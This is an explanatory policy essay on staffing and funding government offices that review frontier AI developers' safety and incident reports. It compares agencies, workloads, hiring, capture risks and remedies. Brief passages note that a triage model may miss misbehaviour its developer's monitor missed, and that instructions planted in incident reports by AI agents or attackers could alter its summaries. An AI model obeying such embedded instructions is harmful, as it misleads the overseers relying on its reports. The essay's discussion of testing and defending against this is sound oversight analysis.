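New York will instead fund its new office in the Department of Financial Services with fees from the developers it oversees, as the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains. The office will assess those fees itself. It can also write and enforce rules, an authority that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls broad. The department has some relevant experience, because since 2017 banks and insurers have had to notify it of cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours.

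The table compares five public bodies. The last three rows give the most recent well-documented figures, which may since have changed.

| Body | Staff and money | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2 positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53 | Receive and review reports |
| New York's new office | Fees on developers | Write rules, enforce them, assess developers |
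| European AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict them |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Test models, with developers' consent |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, when it was the AI Safety Institute | Test models, with developers' consent |

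These figures measure different things, since many of the European office's staff promote AI research and adoption and don't read safety reports. But the office can also draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who are not allowed to work for AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert", which can lead to an investigation. The Commission also pays contractors for some tests, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million for work on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

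The UK institute has over a hundred times as much money as California has for its two positions. It needs more because it runs its own tests, while California has no testers. California requires developers to send it safety reports, but Britain has no such law.

Other countries show a similar gap between institutions and skills. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI as of 31 August. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying companies' claims. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

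The World Internet Conference is based in China, and staff of AI companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent contributed to the assessment. The assessment relied on public information, so a country could score well for a published reporting law even if nobody there understood the reports, or score badly if it had a skilled team that worked in secret. It therefore probably overstates some countries' ability to interpret the reports. Its researchers warn against treating it as a ranking.

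The scientific panel that advises the United Nations reached a similar conclusion in July, calling the institutions needed for independent risk assessment "embryonic", according to *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express.

Participants in the simulated emergencies described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* found that a government relying on the developer's account of its model could not confidently judge how much danger there was. They also lost time debating what they were facing. National agencies didn't know how exposed their own power grids and computer systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. Even a good report from the developer could not have given them that information. Exercises are weaker evidence than real emergencies.

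### How far two analysts would get

If both of California's positions went to full-time analysts who did nothing but read reports, they would have about 3,500 hours a year between them, or about 1,750 each.

| What arrives in a year | Reports | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly internal-use summaries from five developers | 20 | 175 hours |
| Every loss of control, if five developers each had 80 | 400 | 8.75 hours |
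| A very broad duty to report near misses | 20,000 | 10.5 minutes |

The last row is only an illustration. Axios reported in September that companies were conducting their own inquiries into tens of thousands of cases, not all of which would be reportable under any law. Still, the table shows that the reporting rules affect the workload far more than a few extra positions would. Two capable people could read everything California now requires, but they might not be able to if the state adopts the wider incident reporting that its advisers recommended in November.

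Two analysts would also struggle with full reviews. At the pace of the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, they could review six safety cases a year, with no time left for incidents.

With 20,000 reports, the analysts would skim them all and read a few closely rather than spend ten minutes on each. If skimming took two minutes a report, it would take 667 of their 3,500 hours. In the remaining 2,833 hours, they could read 283 reports closely at ten hours each, or 1.4% of the total.

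Whether that is enough depends on how often the analysts mistake harmless reports for serious ones when they skim, because nearly all the reports are harmless. Suppose that 100 of the 20,000 reports describe something serious. If the analysts pick out 80 of those, and mistakenly pick out 1% of the others, they will have 279 reports to read closely, which they just have time to do. If they mistakenly pick out 5% of the others, they will have 1,075, and the close reading alone would take six people.

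### Why experts are hard to hire

Pay is the obvious obstacle, because no plausible government salary could match what OpenAI offers. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Recruitment is also slow. US federal agencies took an average of 101 days to fill a job in the 2023 fiscal year, and most top-secret clearances in late 2024 took up to about eight months. An expert who had to be hired first and then cleared could wait almost a year to see classified test results. Models have recently held the lead on Epoch AI's index for a median of seven weeks, so at that rate the most capable model would change about seven times during the wait. The European Commission can also hire only EU citizens, with few exceptions, and many people who have worked on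 frontier models are American, British or Chinese.

Some experts accept the pay cut. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute can offer researchers unreleased models to test and a chance to influence policy. An office that mainly files reports would offer neither, so California may find it harder than the UK did to hire well-qualified people, even at the same salary.

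The American think tank CNAS (2025) warned that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. An agency therefore competes for staff with the companies it oversees, and a small team suffers badly when it loses people. If each employee has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, each has a 49% chance of leaving within three years (1 − 0.8³). If the agency can't find replacements, a team of two has about a one-in-four chance of losing everybody in that time, and a team of twelve has about a 1 in 5,500 chance. The true risk for the larger team is higher, because people often leave together when a budget shrinks or a popular director leaves.

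### Experience in industry and the risk of capture

The pool of experts is small. Ziosi and 17 others wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53. By the time it appeared, one of them, Michael Chen, had joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, whose plan for private governance is the main alternative to a central regulator, was at OpenAI. GovAI trains people for the same field. Alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK institute in a single year, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

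These moves can help an agency. Someone who has run a developer's evaluations knows which logs the company keeps and which results it tends to leave out. An outsider would need years to learn this from reports. The state's office has gained a person who helped write a guide to the law it administers.

An official may be less independent if they hope for a job at the company, still own its shares, or have come to see its way of working as the only sensible one. A regulator can address these problems without losing the official's expertise.

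Research on other regulators suggests that the danger is real but varies. In a 2014 study of US bank regulators' careers, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This fits the idea that companies pay for regulatory expertise better than the idea that they reward leniency. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms had generally been tougher on companies, though those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

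Patent examiners are a worrying counterexample. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. An examiner decides many cases alone, and outsiders rarely check whether a particular patent was justified. An AI analyst who decides which confidential reports deserve a second look would be in a similar position. Because the work would be confidential, the analyst also couldn't build a public reputation by doing it well, as a prosecutor can by winning cases.

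An agency should probably worry most about decisions to do nothing. It could require a second person to review a sample of these decisions. It could also bar staff from handling filings from a former employer or a company they are discussing a job with. This would be difficult for a two-person office, because if both analysts had come from OpenAI, neither could handle OpenAI's reports.

Longer bans on joining a company after leaving government give more protection, but they also discourage applicants. An engineer who expects to return to industry in three years is unlikely to accept a job that would keep them out for another two. Shares are also a problem, because an official with a large stake in a developer has a strong financial interest in its success and may be unable to sell quickly.

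### Seven ways to get more expertise

Governments have tried most of the remedies elsewhere. The entries on cost, speed and risk here are rough judgments.

| Remedy | Cost to the public | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay scales | Moderate | Slow if they need new law | Still far below industry pay |
| Secondments | Low | Months | Knowledge leaves with the person |
| Fees on developers | Almost none | One or two years | Dependence on a few payers |
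| A shared analysis centre | Moderate, divided among agencies | Two years or more | Distance from the officials who decide |
| In-house testing | High | Two years or more | Developers can refuse access unless a law requires it |
| Continuous supervision | Moderate | Slow, as it needs legal access | Staff adopt the company's outlook |
| AI tools for triage | Low | Months | Missed reports, and reliance on developers' models |

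#### Pay, secondments and fees

The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, about half of it as an allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. This has been enough to build a respected team. But special pay can take years to arrange. In December 2014, Congress let the Department of Homeland Security create a separate pay system for cybersecurity experts, and the department launched it in November 2021.

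Secondments are a faster way to bring in expertise. Under a 1970 US law, a federal agency can borrow a specialist from a university, a nonprofit or a state government for two years, and extend the loan for another two. Private companies are not eligible, which avoids the worst conflicts of interest but excludes most people who have trained a frontier model. An agency that relies on secondments also has to make departing experts write down what they learned, so that their successors don't have to start again.

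Charging developers fees solves the budget problem. If New York's office cost $10 million a year and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. That is 0.4% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California counts a developer as large. Fees from nuclear plants have long covered most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs.

Critics of fees argue that whoever pays an agency gains influence over it, and their best example is the Office of Thrift Supervision. It regulated American savings banks, which could switch to another regulator. Washington Mutual's fees provided 12% to 15% of the office's revenue before the bank failed in 2008, and a Senate investigation found that the office had been far too lenient with it. New York is in a stronger position because a developer can't switch regulators and still sell its models there.

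Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. The FDA reviews new drugs much faster as a result, but the fees came with deadlines for those reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data. An AI office could take fees without promising quick decisions in return.

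#### A centre that several agencies share

California, New York and Illinois will receive reports from largely the same companies. They could jointly pay for one centre to analyse the reports, rather than each hiring people who understand biological risk, cyberattacks and deceptive models. A team of twelve could include specialists that no two-person office could afford, and it would still function if a few people left.

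Each American state regulates its own insurers, but the state regulators share an office, run by their association, that assesses the risk of the bonds insurers hold. A shared centre can still fall short. For years the office did not itself assess many bonds that a private agency had rated. When ratings of mortgage bonds proved unreliable in the financial crisis, the association hired the investment company PIMCO to estimate the losses, because its own staff could not.

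Developers also benefit from sharing safety information. Ball points out that competitors who exchange it directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a public or private intermediary. A centre that already read every developer's reports could warn one developer about a weakness found at another, if the confidentiality rules allowed it.

Countries, like states, could share testing staff. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most of those countries could not staff a serious testing team alone.

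The drawback of a shared centre is its distance from the agencies that would use its findings. Carlyle Michelson had done the analysis behind his warning about nuclear plants, but the warning didn't reach the people who could use it. The same could happen with a shared centre unless each agency kept at least one person who understood the centre's findings and had the authority to act on them. Otherwise, an analyst in Washington might hold a report on a California company without knowing that someone in Sacramento was waiting for it.

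#### Testing models inside government

Staff who run tests learn things that reports leave out. An engineer who has watched a model run out of its computing budget while still making progress will ask about budgets when reading the next report. Government testers can also use classified information about real attackers, which developers and most private assessors do not have.

The UK institute shows that a government can do this well, but the institute depends on companies' cooperation. A developer in a hurry could legally give it only one week with a new model, or give it an old version. The European AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models but needs to hire or pay people who can. A body with both the legal power and the skilled staff would be better than either, and would cost closer to the UK institute's £66 million than to California's $618,000.

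#### Continuous supervision

Under continuous supervision, an agency assigns staff to one company for a long time and gives them standing access to its information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors who work full-time at each nuclear power plant. They walk around the site, attend meetings and read the plant's own list of problems, most of which never become formal reports. The commission has traditionally moved them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

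Ball opposes a central regulator, but his argument for regulating the company rather than the model supports this approach. He points out that companies update models almost weekly, while the company itself lasts. A supervisor who knew a developer's managers, monitoring and habits would not have to start again with each release. Two supervisors at each of five frontier AI developers would be only ten people.

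Supervisors would notice things between reports. If a company stopped reviewing most changes to its training code in March, they could hear about it that week instead of reading about it in a June summary. They could also see near misses that fell below any reporting threshold.

Supervisors can become too close to the companies they oversee to challenge them. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. His report described excessive deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. Familiarity can also leave supervisors aware of problems but slow to act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Fed's own review concluded that supervisors had recognised some of the problems but had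 not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant also failed to catch the acid corroding its reactor lid.

Rotating supervisors helps reduce deference, and having a separate team review their conclusions can help reduce inaction. Both require more than ten people. Continuous supervision in the United States would also need a new law, because SB 53 gives California no standing access to a developer's records.

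#### AI tools for triage

Language models are good at sorting documents, so an agency could use one to categorize every report and flag the urgent ones. In the example with 20,000 reports, this could save most of the 667 hours the analysts would spend skimming. The model could also match reports in which two companies describe the same fault in different words, a connection that people reading one report at a time often miss. This might have helped car-safety regulators when manufacturers described fires as a "strange odor".

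The danger is that the tool will miss serious reports. Suppose it flags 80 of the 100 serious reports, as the human analysts did, and the agency checks a random sample of 300 unflagged ones. With 20 serious reports among almost 20,000 unflagged ones, the sample has only about a 26% chance of including any of them. If it includes none, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of the unflagged reports are serious, which would still allow almost 200.

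A better check is for the agency to plant reports it knows are serious, as a developer can do to test its own monitor. If the tool flags 40 of 50, the agency can estimate that the tool catches about 80% of serious reports, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. The planted reports have to resemble real ones, and they can't include a kind of incident that nobody has thought of.

The best tools for this work come from the companies whose reports the agency is reading. That creates several separate problems:

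- A model may fail to recognise a type of misbehaviour in a report for the same reason that its developer's monitoring, built on the same model, failed to stop it.
- Sending one company's confidential report to a competitor's model could expose trade secrets, and sending it to the company's own model could reveal what the agency finds suspicious.
- Incident reports often contain text written by AI agents or attackers, and instructions in that text could change how the model summarises the report.
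- A developer could change the model or withdraw it, and leave the agency with a backlog.

An agency can reduce most of these risks. It could run a downloadable model on its own computers, which protects confidentiality and prevents the developer from changing the model. Downloadable models are generally a little less capable than the best commercial ones, but sorting reports doesn't require the best. The agency could also have models from two companies read each report, and have a person review any report they classify differently. If each model missed 20% of serious reports and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same serious report 4% of the time. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be higher.

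An agency that buys the tool still needs to hire analysts. They have to write the test reports, decide what counts as serious, and read and interpret the few hundred reports that the tool flags.

### The case against large public teams

Legislators are likely to object first to the cost. On the assumptions used earlier for an ideal agency, a staff of 35 could review 80 safety cases a year and repeat a tenth of the tests. At $309,000 each, the average for California's two positions, they would cost about $10.8 million a year, not counting computers and secure rooms. Ball says that a few companies build all the frontier models, so the government can follow what they do under the law without a massive increase in its capacity.

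He is right that the small number of companies keeps the task manageable, and it also keeps the cost low. Divided among five developers, $10.8 million is about $2.2 million each, which fees could cover. Nobody knows how far a skilled agency would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so comparing its cost with the $1 billion in damage that defines a catastrophic risk in California's law proves little by itself. The agency would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of a $1 billion loss by about one percentage point.

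A stronger objection is that states would duplicate one another's work. Three states with 35 people each would together spend over $32 million to read much the same reports, and they would compete for the same experts. They would also take experts from METR, universities and private auditors, whose work the agencies use.

California can accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own incident rules, which could end duplicate reporting. But according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the federal standard need not require any report to California, so the state could lose the reports its own staff were learning from. It would do better to require a copy of each federal report as a condition of the exemption, if the law allows that, or to help pay for a shared centre.

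Opponents of large teams can also point out that politicians can easily disband them and lose expertise that took years to build. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting its funding, when the office had about 140 staff and over two decades of experience explaining technical questions to legislators. The US AI Safety Institute lost its first director in February 2025, soon after a change of president, and became CAISI a few months later with a different mission.

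Supporters can reply that this is a reason to spread the expertise. When President Trump ended federal reporting in January 2025, the states could still create their own rules, and three did. Some duplication between the states and the federal government therefore protects against a reversal like this one. Fees also help because they remove the easiest excuse for a cut, although a hostile legislature can abolish a fee as easily as a budget. An agency can also limit the damage by publishing its methods and keeping orderly records of its past judgments, so that a successor could resume the work.

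Private bodies would still be partly exposed to politics, since most proposals would require them to hold a government licence. They can also lose staff to developers as easily as public bodies can.

The objections are generally much stronger against building several large teams at once than against giving each agency a few good analysts. California could go from two positions to four for another $618,000 a year, but it would first have to decide whether those staff should run a reporting website or read what developers submit through it.
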